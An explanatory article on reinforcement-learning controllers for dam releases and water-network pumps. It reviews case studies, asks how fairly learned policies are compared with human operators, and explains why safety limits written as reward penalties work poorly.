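# Safety constraints and specification failures in reinforcement learning for reservoirs and water networks

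## How dams and water networks are operated, and what reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself to favour the actions that bring the highest total over time. Researchers are trying it for deciding how much water a dam releases and when the pumps in a town's water network run. *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024) traces the first use of reinforcement learning in water management to 1996. Traditionally, a human operator makes these decisions from a written schedule. A learning controller has to run the same plant and serve the same conflicting purposes.

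### The reservoir

A dam blocks a river and stores its water in a reservoir. Inflow is the water that arrives from upstream, storage is the volume behind the dam at a given moment, and release is what the operator lets out on purpose through turbines, outlet pipes or gates. A spillway is a separate passage that carries floodwater past the dam before it can pour over the top. Spill is the water that leaves because the reservoir has no room for it. From one time step to the next, these quantities obey a simple balance:

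S(t+1) = S(t) + inflow − release − evaporation − spill

The operator controls only the release, and does so imperfectly because the inflow becomes known only at the end of the time step, after the release decision. *Model Predictive Control of water resources systems* (Castelletti, Ficchì and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes the release the operator decides on from the actual release. The two differ when the lake holds too little water to carry out the decision, or when it overflows.

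Most large reservoirs serve several purposes, and designers divide the storage between them. *Hydrologic Engineering Requirements for Reservoirs* (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 1997) describes a typical reservoir with three zones. The bottom zone is inactive and holds sediment and a minimum pool. The middle zone serves water supply, hydropower, irrigation and other uses together. The top zone is exclusive to one purpose, usually flood control, and is normally empty. Folsom Reservoir in California, the test case of Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, holds 966 thousand acre-feet (1.19 cubic kilometres), and in the wet season the flood space takes up to 575 thousand of that, nearly 60%. Its spillway can pass 567,000 cubic feet per second, more than four times the 130,000 that the river below can safely carry, so the city downstream can flood even when the dam itself is safe.

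A reservoir simple enough to calculate by hand shows how the purposes conflict. Suppose it holds 100 million cubic metres, all of it usable, and let every volume below be in millions of cubic metres. Each week, towns and farms need 10, evaporation takes 1, and the river downstream can carry 20 without damage. The water surface is 60 metres above the turbines when the reservoir is full and 40 metres above them when it is half full.

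| | Lake starts full (100) | Lake starts half full (50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One flood week: inflow 60, release 20 | 39 spills, so the river carries 59 | No spill; storage ends at 89 |
| Twelve dry weeks: inflow 3 a week | Full supply throughout; 4 left | Full supply for six weeks, then a total shortage of 46 |
| Energy from releasing 10 | About 1,390 MWh | About 930 MWh |

The flood figures come from the balance. It gives 100 + 60 − 20 − 1 = 139, and the 39 that do not fit flow down the river in addition to the 20 released. The energy figures are the weight of the water times the height it falls times a turbine efficiency of 0.85, the value Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi use for Folsom. Keeping the lake full helps supply and power but leaves less room for floodwater.

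Calculation alone cannot settle how much flood risk to accept in exchange for less drought risk. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same tension for a lake with farms downstream and residents on its shores, and leaves the choice to decision makers, such as a government. Supply purposes also compete with each other during drought. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers notes that when shared storage runs low, uses that need large releases compete with uses that small releases could sustain for longer.

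### The distribution network

A distribution network moves treated water from a source to its customers. Pumps push the water through pipes and up into elevated tanks, the tanks supply the town by gravity, and valves direct or throttle the flow. Pressure has to stay high enough at every junction for water to reach upper floors and fire hydrants. The tanks store water over hours, much as a reservoir stores it over months. Where electricity prices vary with time, an operator can fill the tanks when prices are low and turn the pumps off when they are high.

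Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski (2022), in *The Pump Scheduling Problem*, describe a real utility with four pumps and two elevated tanks that together hold 16,000 cubic metres. Its operators fill the tanks before the daily peak in consumption, then let the level fall so that the water turns over and stays fresh. They keep at least 3 of a possible 10 metres of water in the tanks as a reserve for unexpected events. They generally use each pump at most once a day to limit wear.

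Engineers usually test a pumping plan on a hydraulic simulator, and the most common is EPANET, free software from the US Environmental Protection Agency. From a description of the network and its demands, it computes the flow in each pipe, the pressure at each junction, the water level in each tank, and the energy and cost of pumping. In demand-driven mode, it assumes that every customer receives their full demand and calculates the resulting pressures, while in pressure-driven mode it reduces delivery where pressure is low. The choice matters when training a controller, because in demand-driven mode a shortage shows up only as an implausibly low pressure and never as missing water.

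EPANET is also slow for trial-and-error learning. In *Gym4ReaL*, a public set of test problems, one practice run on the EPANET network takes about 73 seconds of computing, while a simulated year at the dam takes 0.045 seconds (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025).

### How operators and engineers choose releases now

The oldest method is the rule curve, a written schedule of target levels through the year. The related seasonal guide curve, in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-9*, sets the highest level that flood control allows on each date. For the small reservoir, a rule curve might set a target of 50 at the start of the flood season and 95 at the start of the dry one. Operators like such curves because anyone can read and check them. The Corps runs more than 700 dams, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and its districts work from water control manuals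 that explain how to decide releases. The weakness of a fixed curve is that it reflects past weather. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Upstream reservoir operation and downstream floodplain risk* (2026), add that many dams are kept close to full for most of the year to maximise power, which leaves the curve little room to adapt.

Stochastic dynamic programming computes a release for every situation in advance. The analyst cuts storage into levels, gives each possible inflow a probability, and works backwards from the end of the planning period. At each level s, the method picks the release u that achieves

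H_t(s) = min over u of E[ cost now + H_{t+1}(next storage) ]

where H_t(s) is the lowest expected cost from step t onwards and E is the average over inflows. For one or two reservoirs this works very well. The trouble is growth: with 100 levels per reservoir, one reservoir means 100 cases to evaluate at each step, two mean 10,000 and three mean a million. Each extra piece of information, such as the depth of the snow upstream, multiplies the cases again and needs its own probability model.

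In direct policy search, the engineer picks a formula for the release with a few adjustable numbers, instead of computing a table of costs. An example is "release 10 while storage is below a, and b more for each unit above it". A computer simulates thousands of pairs of a and b over decades of inflow, keeps the pairs that score best on the stated objectives, and varies them to find better ones. The objectives can take almost any form, including the height of the worst flood. Dynamic programming handles that objective badly because it needs costs that add up step by step. But the numbers found by direct policy search may fit quirks of the inflow record used in the search, and the search can only find release rules that the chosen formula can express.

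Model predictive control does most of its computation during operation. At each step a computer uses the current state and a forecast to find the best sequence of actions over the next hours or days, carries out only the first, and then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Suppose the small reservoir stands at 70 and the forecast gives inflows of 10 this week and 60 next week. Releasing the usual 10 now leaves 69, and next week 8 will spill even with the release at its safe maximum. Releasing 20 now leaves 59, which is low enough to avoid a spill next week, with storage ending at 98. The controller therefore releases 20 this week and recalculates in seven days. Castelletti and colleagues list as one of the method's strengths that it can directly include physical and legal limits, such as a minimum release. Its simplest form treats the forecast as certain, and more elaborate forms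 plan for several possible futures.

Reinforcement learning has the same aim as dynamic programming but doesn't need an exhaustive grid or explicit probabilities. The program learns from simulated experience, so it can account for snowpack, forecasts and several reservoirs at once, and it can use any simulator that runs fast enough. After training, it can choose an action in a fraction of a second without solving an optimisation problem during operation. However, nobody can usually show that the resulting policy is the best possible, even for the simulator. Training also has to happen in a simulator because an untrained program's mistakes could cause floods at a real dam.

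### The terms of reinforcement learning

The state is the information that determines what can happen next. In the small reservoir, that is the storage and the week of the year, plus whatever helps to predict inflow. Salaorni and colleagues give their dam controller the water level, an average of recent demand, and the date as a position on a circle, so that 31 December is next to 1 January. Their pump controller receives tank levels, junction pressures, an estimate of demand, and the time of day. When a controller receives only part of the state, researchers call its input an observation.

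An action is what the controller can do in one step. In the small reservoir, it is any release from 0 to 20, and in a network, it is one combination of pumps on and off (four pumps give 16 combinations). The reward is the number the controller receives after each step. For the small reservoir, let it be minus 1 for each unit of unmet demand and minus 5 for each unit spilled. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, so a rule curve that an operator follows faithfully is also a policy, though not a trained one. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) describes a network of reservoirs the same way, with levels as state, releases as action, random rainfall, and a reward for keeping levels within a desired range.

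Training aims at the long-run sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Take the two weeks from the forecast example, with γ = 0.99. A policy that releases 10 and then 20 earns 0 in the first week and −40 in the second, a total of −39.6. A policy that releases 20 both times earns 0. The first week's reward is identical in both cases, although that was the week in which the mistake happened, and connecting a late loss to an early action is much of what makes learning hard. The value of γ is also a judgement about time. With weekly steps, a loss half a year away keeps 77% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and only 6% at γ = 0.9.

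An episode is one practice run from a starting state to a stopping point. Salaorni and colleagues use one-year episodes for their dam. Donâncio and colleagues use one-day episodes of 1,440 one-minute steps for their pumps, and each episode starts at the tank level where the previous one ended.

A handful of algorithms recur in the water literature:

- Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run reward for every pair of state and action, and corrects the entry after each step.
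- A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, and suits short lists of actions such as pumps on or off.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself, in steps small enough to keep training stable.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains one network to choose a continuous action, such as a release, and a second to judge it.
- Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) adds a second judge and believes the more pessimistic of the two, which curbs DDPG's habit of overestimating.
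- Soft actor-critic (SAC) also rewards variety in the actions, so that the policy keeps exploring.

### Four ways to go wrong

When a trained controller disappoints, engineers need to know which of four things happened, because the remedies differ.

A constraint violation occurs when the system crosses a stated safety limit, such as when a tank drops to 2.8 metres and the operators' minimum is 3 metres. The term applies whatever the cause.

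A specification failure is a flaw in the written objective that lets a controller score well on it while doing badly at what its designers wanted. For instance, the water network reward in *Gym4ReaL* counts the share of demand supplied and the risk of tank overflow but has no term for electricity. That is reasonable in a test problem, but a utility that trained a controller on it could get one that scores very well while pumping through the most expensive hours of the day. Hayes and colleagues explain that such gaps are easy to leave because an engineer who writes a single reward is guessing both what the decision makers prefer and how the trained policy will respond to that reward.

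A failure to learn occurs when a controller performs badly even in the conditions it trained in, though its objective may be fine. For example, a pump controller that explores by switching at random rarely leaves one pump on for six hours, so it settles on a poor schedule. Donâncio and colleagues warn of this risk at their utility, where good operation means repeating one action over many steps.

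Some failures appear only under conditions that were absent from training. For example, a dam controller that performed well over forty simulated years might keep storing water for the summer during an inflow twice as large as any in the simulation.

The long-run score on the written objective, measured under training conditions, helps distinguish the causes. A poor score suggests a learning problem. If the score is good but the people who wrote the objective still dislike the policy's behavior under those conditions, the objective is at fault. If problems appear only in new conditions, the training experience was too narrow. A violation can also occur without any of these faults. If the small reservoir starts a week half full and 90 arrives without warning, then 50 + 90 − 20 − 1 = 119, which exceeds its capacity of 100, so at least 19 will spill under any policy that keeps its release within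 the safe limit.

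## Learned controllers for dams, reservoirs and pumps

Research on learned controllers for water has grown quickly. Javed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leak Management in Water Distribution Networks Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted 30 publications on reinforcement learning and distribution networks for 2020 and 151 for 2024. In a typical reservoir experiment, researchers train a policy in a simulator, run it on several past years of inflow, and compare its results with those the operators achieved in the same years. The learned policy tends to do better, but the significance of that result depends on the details of the comparison.

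### Reservoirs

In *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to learn release policies with deep networks, for Bansagar Dam in central India. They link severe floods there in 2016 and 2018 to the practice of filling the reservoir early in the monsoon, which left no room for later storms. They fitted models that predict inflow from rainfall, trained DDPG, TD3 and SAC on data from 2012 to 2018, and tested the policies on data from 2019. SAC failed to learn. DDPG and TD3 both scored far above the baseline, but the baseline was only a fixed schedule. It sets a release for each ten-day period from November to June (73.1 cubic metres per second in early November, 12.5 in late May), and in the other months it releases whatever flows in, so monsoon floods pass straight through the dam.

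The Bansagar reward also fails to penalise a huge early release, because its formula for flood damage uses the highest reservoir level over 14 days and ignores the flow in the river below. Wang and colleagues list a more realistic damage model as future work. They also found that a DDPG policy trained directly on the recorded inflows did badly in 2019, while policies trained on modelled inflows did well. They suspect that it overfitted to the years it was trained on.

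Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi had far more data for Folsom, with 65 years of monthly inflows, and they added 100 years of synthetic ones. They trained DDPG, TD3 and two versions of SAC, then ran the policies through the same 65 years. They compared the results with past operation and with the standard operating policy, a textbook rule that releases the full demand whenever the reservoir holds enough and otherwise empties it.

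| | Share of demand supplied | Shortage in the worst year | Chance that a month of shortage is followed by one without | Energy per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past operation | 90% | 70% | 27% | 691 GWh |
| Standard operating policy | 97% | 71% | 23% | 700 GWh |
| SAC (2018 version) | 91% | 63% | 45% | 709 GWh |
| TD3 | 91% | 62% | 37% | 706 GWh |
| DDPG | 91% | 76% | 39% | 684 GWh |

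SAC and TD3 hedge: they allow small shortages now to reduce the chance of a severe one later. SAC supplies 6 percentage points less of the total demand than the standard policy, but its worst year is 8 points milder. This follows from the reward function, which subtracts the square of each shortage, so one shortage of 20 is penalized as much as four of 10. DDPG used the same reward function but did worse than past operation on energy and on the worst year. Its total reward was also the lowest of the four, which suggests that it failed to learn, not that the objective was bad.

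*Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management* (Campo Carrera and Udias, 2025) describes a SAC controller for Baba, a small reservoir in Ecuador's Guayas basin. Baba holds about 70 million cubic metres and has two 21-megawatt turbines. It also diverts water from the Quevedo River to the much larger Daule-Peripa reservoir, where a second plant uses the water again. Every hour, the controller sets the power of each turbine and the opening of a gate on the diversion. The reward is Baba's revenue plus the estimated revenue from the diverted water at the second plant, minus penalties for high water levels, frequent turbine starts, running turbines outside their efficient range, and flow over an ungated spillway.

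Their simulator contains a neural network fitted to the utility's hourly records from 2015 to 2024. They trained seven versions of the controller, with different network and training settings, on a synthetic inflow series covering 1950 to 2015, then tested them by replaying 2015 to 2024. Past operation earned $153.7 million over that decade. The learned policies earned 2.13% to 9.43% more, averaging 7.0%. The highest flow over the ungated spillway fell from 1,136 cubic metres per second to between 1,035 and 1,055, a cut of 7% to 9%.

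Much of the extra revenue came from water that used to spill. Flow over the ungated spillway fell by 14% to 39%, and the policies sent more water to Daule-Peripa. They also increased turbine wear by starting units more often. Operators had started a unit 0.36 times a day on average; the most profitable policy did so 0.44 times and another 1.09 times, three times the historical rate, for a gain of only 4.66%. The lower flood peak is probably weak evidence of skill. At 1,136 cubic metres per second the reservoir would fill in about 17 hours, so no policy can change the peak much, and all seven ended up within 2% of each other.

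No algorithm was clearly best across the three dams. SAC failed at Bansagar but had the best rewards at Folsom. At Baba, SAC worked but PPO did not, despite extensive tuning.

A river with many dams is harder to control because a single controller for all of them has to handle too many combinations. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2026) gives each reservoir its own policy, which uses local conditions, delayed readings from neighbouring reservoirs and a weather forecast. Three rules borrowed from models of starling flocks coordinate the policies. Alignment pulls neighbouring releases towards each other, separation keeps them from becoming identical, and cohesion steers their total towards the flow that the river's ecology needs. A language model uses templates to set the weights of the rules based on weather alerts and regulations. In California's dry season, alignment gets 0.6 of the weight.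 When a storm approaches, alignment drops to 0.2 and separation rises to 0.6.

Fu and colleagues trained MARLIN on data from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on 2024. Even without the language model, it reached a performance score of 78.9%, against 59.8% to 64.2% for three other multi-agent learning methods. Its speed advantage matters little in practice. It chose releases for 100 reservoirs in 19 milliseconds, while centralised model predictive control took 393, but the largest real river system they simulated has 31 dams, and dam operation can easily tolerate a half-second delay. Their result on noise is more relevant. With 15% measurement error, MARLIN kept 91% of its performance and predictive control kept 43%. But they compared MARLIN with only one predictive controller, and not with what the operators of those dams did in 2024.

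### Choosing among several objectives

Each of these controllers was trained to optimize a single number, so someone had to decide in advance how much a flood counts against a shortage. The alternative is to compute many policies and let the decision makers choose from the Pareto set, which contains every policy that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, if in an average year at a small reservoir policy A leaves a shortage of 10 units and spills 40, policy B leaves a shortage of 25 and spills 15, and policy C leaves a shortage of 30 and spills 20, then B dominates C because it has less shortage and less spill. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so the Pareto set contains both.

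Researchers often score such a set by its hypervolume. They pick a poor outcome as a reference point, here a shortage of 50 and a spill of 50, and measure the area between it and the policies. Policy A covers 40 × 10 = 400, policy B covers 25 × 35 = 875, and they overlap by 25 × 10 = 250, so together they cover 1,025. A method that found only B would score 85% of that. With four objectives, the area becomes a four-dimensional volume.

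*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) used this measure on a model of the Nile. The controller sets monthly releases from four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt over 20 years. Its four objectives are to reduce irrigation shortages in Egypt, reduce them in Sudan, keep the water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam at a sufficient level, and generate more hydropower from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. The paper compares three learning methods with EMODPS, a specialised form of direct policy search from the water field.

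| Method | Hypervolume, relative to EMODPS | Trade-off policies found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS (learning) | 68% | 41 |
| PCN (learning) | 10% | 51 |
| CapQL (learning) | 1% | 9 |

(Their text puts CapQL at 10–11%, but the hypervolumes they list work out at 1%.)

Osika and colleagues attribute the gap to poor exploration and the size of the problem. When they merged the results of several training runs, PCN and GPI-LS had many more policies than a single run had found, apparently because each run had explored only part of the possible trade-offs. EMODPS found about the same number every time.

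The task probably contributed as well. Direct policy search scores a complete 20-year simulation, so it doesn't need to trace a later shortage to a particular month's release, whereas the learning methods do. It may also have had more simulated experience. The learning methods trained for 200,000 monthly steps, about 830 passes through the 20 years, while EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations. If each evaluation was a full pass, as is usual in direct policy search, EMODPS had 24 times as much experience. Osika and colleagues chose both budgets by checking when the methods stopped improving, so extra steps might not have closed the gap. For a government that wants to see its options on a river like this one, direct policy search is currently the better-supported choice.

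### Pumps

Work on pumps started with a narrower problem, finding good pump speeds for a single moment. Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020) trained a variant of DQN to do this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*. The controller reads the pressure at every junction, then raises or lowers one pump's speed by a small step or leaves all speeds unchanged. The objective gives half its weight to the share of junctions with acceptable pressure, 5/16 to pump efficiency, and 3/16 to supplying customers from the pumps rather than the tanks. On two standard test networks, the larger of which has 399 junctions and five pumping stations, the controller reached about 98% of the best conventional optimiser's score in about half the time.

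This controller could not have handled a real utility's daily operations. It does not plan for later hours, and because its objective discourages any flow into or out of the tanks, it would never fill them at night, when electricity is cheap. It also needs a pressure reading from every junction. *From Rule-based to Agentic*, a 2026 simulation of drainage pumps in a Chinese city, calls predictive control impractical for the same reason, and its language-model controller uses sensors at only 13 points in the sewers.

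Hajgató and colleagues took a precaution that others could copy. In addition to the reward, they tracked how close the final pump settings came to the optimiser's score and how many steps the controller took to reach those settings. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it, as a reason not to trust a rising reward on its own.

Later systems plan over time. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) considers tank levels, electricity tariffs and demand forecasts, and starts its search from settings in the operating record. In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to forecast demand from descriptions of local events, such as a sports match, and a neural network to set the pumps and valves. They trained the network by making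 small random changes to its parameters and moving them in the direction that lowered the loss, which is closer to direct policy search than to reinforcement learning.

Their headline result comes from an EPANET example network of 97 nodes, where the control rules supplied with the network used 30 MWh per hour and the learned controller used 0.85. However, pressure fell below the minimum of 20 psi (about 14 metres of water) 15% of the time with the learned controller, compared with 3% under the rules. Under the rules, pressure also exceeded the maximum 93% of the time. The rules pump far too hard, so almost any controller that pumped less would save a lot of energy and run into low pressure more often. Salaorni and colleagues suggest using the rules stored in EPANET files as an expert policy for learning programs to imitate, but the rules for this network, at least, set a very low standard.

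Outperforming a robust predictive controller would be much stronger evidence for a learned pump scheduler than outperforming an example file. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes such a controller, which allows for errors in the demand forecast. The method first estimates how wrong the predicted tank levels can be. At each step it then optimises a plan that specifies how the pumps will respond to errors as they appear, while keeping the tanks within their limits. On a model of the network in Randers, a Danish town, it kept to the limits better than two simpler forms of predictive control at a similar cost.

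### What a win over past operation proves

If a learned policy beats ten years of actual operation on the real inflows, that supports using it only if several conditions hold, and published comparisons often fail to meet them.

A fair comparison between a learned policy and human operators requires that the policy had no more information than the operators did. Tofighi, Gurbuz and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Framework for Flood Mitigation*, trained and tested a DQN policy on the 2008 flood at Coralville Reservoir in Iowa. Peak damage was $576 million, compared with $644 million under the operators' gate settings. But the policy had trained 10,000 times on a flood that the operators were seeing for the first time. On the 2013 flood, peak damage was 10% higher under the policy than under the operators.

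Another policy, trained on randomly altered versions of the 2008 inflow, cut the 2013 peak damage by 20%. This is better evidence for learning than the original result, because the policy was not trained on the 2013 flood.

At Baba, the policies trained on different inflows from those in the test, which is a strength, but the evaluation still involves some hindsight. Campo Carrera and Udias fitted the simulator partly to the test years, and the 9.43% comes from the policy that did best in the test, out of seven. A utility that had to pick one in advance should expect something closer to the average of 7%. The controller also receives the current hour's inflow, which the researchers reconstructed afterwards from changes in storage, though this is probably a small advantage in most hours.

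Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a controller's results with the best possible results, which shows how much room for improvement is left in a way that a comparison with operators alone cannot. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a program that trades electricity by pumping water uphill and releasing it later. The program uses only past and present information, while the best possible profit is calculated by dynamic programming with all the prices known.

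Energy from learned policies and past operation should also be measured the same way. The 691 GWh for past operation at Folsom comes from a government report, while the learned policies' energy is calculated from a formula with a fixed turbine efficiency. In that table, SAC beats past operation by 17 GWh a year, but the standard operating policy, a crude rule that Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi say operators rarely follow, also beats it by 9 GWh. Since that rule achieves about half of SAC's improvement, some of the improvement may come from the model rather than better operation. Campo Carrera and Udias checked for this by running the historical actions through their simulator, which gave total revenue within 0.89% of the recorded figure. That difference is small next to a gain of 9.43%, but it is a large part of the 2.13% that their weakest policy achieved.

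Operators may also have had duties that the reward leaves out. Folsom's managers coordinate its releases with those of other reservoirs that serve cities, farms and rivers across California. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi acknowledge this, but for simplicity they use average past releases as the demand. If the managers held water back one summer because another reservoir could cover the need, that would count as a shortage in the study. At Baba, the reward includes a fixed amount of energy at the second plant for each cubic metre diverted, but it has no term for people who use the Quevedo River downstream, where that water would otherwise have gone.

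Floods make this harder to judge because an operator who opens the gates early may be protecting the dam against a larger flood than the one that arrives. Replaying only the flood that occurred doesn't measure that protection. In the Coralville simulation, for example, keeping the gates shut throughout 2008 produced about the same peak damage as the operators' actions, which makes their early releases look pointless.

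A learned policy that beats past operation shows that the old rules can be improved, but a better rule curve might capture most of that improvement. Campo Carrera and Udias tested no other optimiser. Tofighi and colleagues also tested a genetic algorithm, which evolves a fixed sequence of gate settings. It cut peak damage to $606 million, achieving more than half of the learned policy's improvement. Results against strong methods are mixed. Reinforcement learning did clearly worse on the Nile, but Tofighi and colleagues describe a study at China's Huanren Reservoir in which a DQN outperformed both ordinary and stochastic dynamic programming.

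A learned controller that does better on average in a fair comparison can still fail disastrously in a rare event. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that learned policies in power systems perform well on average but do not guarantee that a plant will follow its schedule in the worst case. At a dam, ten years of extra revenue would not make up for one failure. The best of these results, from Baba and the 2013 flood at Coralville, justify testing a controller alongside the operators, but not giving it control of the gates.

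### From simulation to the control room

A controller can go through two stages between replaying old data and direct control. In the first, it runs on live data but nobody acts on its output, which takes few resources and shows how it handles faulty sensors and late readings. In the second, it recommends a release that an operator accepts or rejects. Under direct control, its output moves the gates and pumps without anyone approving each step.

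Papers in this field do not always distinguish these stages clearly. Tofighi and colleagues use "policy deployment" to mean running the policy inside a hydraulic model. Hajgató and colleagues use "real-time" in their title to mean that the controller is fast enough to keep up with a network, and they tested it in EPANET simulations. Fu and colleagues write that MARLIN "prevented infrastructure failures for 2.1 million residents" during a Texas winter storm, but this happened in a simulation. The results for Bansagar, Folsom, Baba and the Nile also come from simulators.

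Wang and colleagues planned to install their system at Bansagar to help the human operators. A trial may be easier to arrange at Baba, since Campo Carrera works for the part of Ecuador's state power company that runs the dam. He and Udias suggest that operators could choose among the learned policies as conditions change, which would make the system advisory.

Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi note that practitioners have been slow to adopt most reservoir optimisation methods, and that neural networks make this worse because their recommendations are hard to understand and justify. Fu and colleagues concede that few water managers have evaluated MARLIN.

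Readers can evaluate an agency's or vendor's claim that a learned controller has been used in practice only if it includes the plant, the dates, whether the controller advised operators or issued commands itself, and how often operators rejected its output. Without these details, a reported percentage of energy saved could come from a year of operation or a short simulation.

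## Safety limits written as penalties in the reward

The commonest way to give a learning controller a safety limit is to subtract points whenever the system crosses it:

reward = benefit − weight × violation

The benefit might be revenue or water supplied. The violation might be measured as the number of days beyond the limit, the distance beyond it, or the square of that distance, as with the shortages at Folsom. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a logarithmic penalty for two linked reservoirs. Such a penalty rises more and more steeply as the water nears the edge of its range, so it applies before the water gets there.

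### The weight is a price

Suppose that holding extra water behind a dam earns 1 point a day for 120 days each year, and brings a 2% annual chance of a flood that keeps the reservoir above its safe maximum for five days. If the penalty is 500 points for each of those five days, the expected penalty is 2% of 2,500, or 50 points a year, which is less than the 120 points earned by holding the water. Training therefore favours a policy that takes the risk, even though the daily penalty is 500 times the daily reward. The same is true for any penalty below 1,200 points a day, where the expected penalty reaches 120 points a year.

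Some researchers set such penalties in money. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) sets the penalty for generating too little power in dollars per megawatt and the bonus for keeping water in reserve in dollars per million cubic metres. Penalties in points without a unit work the same way, and the break-even penalty changes when any other term in the reward does. If electricity prices double and holding the water earns 2 points a day, the break-even penalty rises to 2,400. It also rises to 2,400 if the training simulator produces the flood only half as often as the real river does. In either case, a penalty of 1,500, which would have prevented the breach before, is no longer enough.

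A penalty also gives poor control over how often violations happen. Suppose the dam's owner accepts at most a 1% chance of a breach each year, and holding half of the extra water carries exactly that risk. Holding half earns 50 points a year, less than half of the 120 earned by holding all of it, because turbines get less energy from each unit of water when the lake is lower.

| Extra water held | Chance of a breach | Score at weight 500 | Score at weight 1,100 | Score at weight 1,300 |
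| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2% | 70 | 10 | −10 |
| Half | 1% | 25 | −5 | −15 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner wants the middle row, but no weight produces it. The best score comes from holding everything when the weight is below 1,200 and nothing when it is above. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show that this can happen in any problem where the trade-off curve between performance and the limit is non-convex. They also tried 20 weights, spanning six orders of magnitude, on a two-class classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run.

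Their other objection concerns accountability. If an engineer raises the permitted chance of a breach from zero to 2%, anyone can see that the requirement is weaker. Lowering the penalty weight from 1,300 to 1,100 has the same effect in the example, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from their argument because these penalize only the amount by which a solution exceeds a limit. A reservoir penalty also applies only to violations, but training averages it over many simulated years, so it becomes a weight times the rate of violations. The argument therefore applies to any limit on that rate. It doesn't apply if the owner will accept no violations and a policy without violations exists. In that case, a large enough weight is correct in principle.

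### Why a huge weight is no cure

In practice, very large weights make learning harder. The flood in the example has a 35% chance of never occurring in 52 simulated years, in which case the weight has no effect on training. Longer simulations help, but the signal stays noisy. The penalty for breaches in a single year has a standard deviation seven times its average at every weight, because a larger weight scales up both numbers equally. If the program updates the policy after every ten simulated years, about 82% of the updates contain no breach and push the policy towards holding the water. At a weight of 10,000, each of the remaining updates contains a loss about 40 times the total earned from the water in those ten years.

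Designers can give the policy a more frequent signal by starting the penalty before the limit is reached. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kwon and Kim, 2026) does this for a pumped-storage plant, which stores energy by pumping water uphill. The simulator stops the plant from generating when the reservoir is less than 5% full and from pumping when it is more than 95% full, while the penalty begins at 10% and 90%. The drawback is that the policy learns to avoid some storage it could safely use.

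Large penalty weights also make the policy too cautious. At 10,000 points a day, giving up the 120 points yields a higher expected reward even if the chance of a breach is only 0.24% a year, or about once in 400 years. An owner who would have accepted a 1% chance loses water and power for protection they didn't ask for, and has less water stored when a drought comes.

A large penalty can also reduce the influence of the other aims on training. Training programs often rescale rewards to keep them at a moderate size. If a penalty of 10,000 becomes −1, a day's gain of 1 becomes 0.0001, and the difference in reward between a good release and a mediocre one on an ordinary day is then too small to affect learning much. With several penalties, each weight also has to be in proportion to the rest. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*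 uses a reward with eight weighted terms, and the weights differ between the two controllers it trains.

A high penalty worked badly in a study by Park and colleagues. Their 100-megawatt plant cannot run at very low power, and the range it can deliver shifts as the reservoir fills and empties. The controller commits the plant to an amount of power for each hour of the next day. The market pays for that commitment, and the plant then buys back any shortfall, on average at about the same price, so committing to an impossible amount costs almost nothing. To discourage such commitments, the researchers penalized the controller during training by $50 for each megawatt of shortfall in each five-minute step.

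With the penalty, the median shortfall over 48 test days was still 74 megawatt-steps a day, or about 6 megawatt-hours, and the plant earned $4,270 a day. In another trained version, software corrected impossible promises before they reached the market. The median shortfall was then zero, and the plant earned $7,583 a day. Earnings varied three times as much between training runs with the penalty as with the correction.

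Park and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the profit from making commitments that the plant cannot meet. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A charge of $50 per five-minute step comes to $600 per megawatt-hour, far above usual wholesale electricity prices, so violations should rarely have been profitable for a well-trained policy. Some training runs broke the limit heavily and others not at all, which suggests that the penalty was hard to learn from rather than too low.

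### Physical limits and limits that the system can cross

Some limits need no penalty because nothing can cross them. A dam cannot release water it doesn't hold, so if a controller sets too large a release, the simulator clips it to the nearest possible one. But a real reservoir can exceed its maximum flood level, so the simulator has to allow this and record it.

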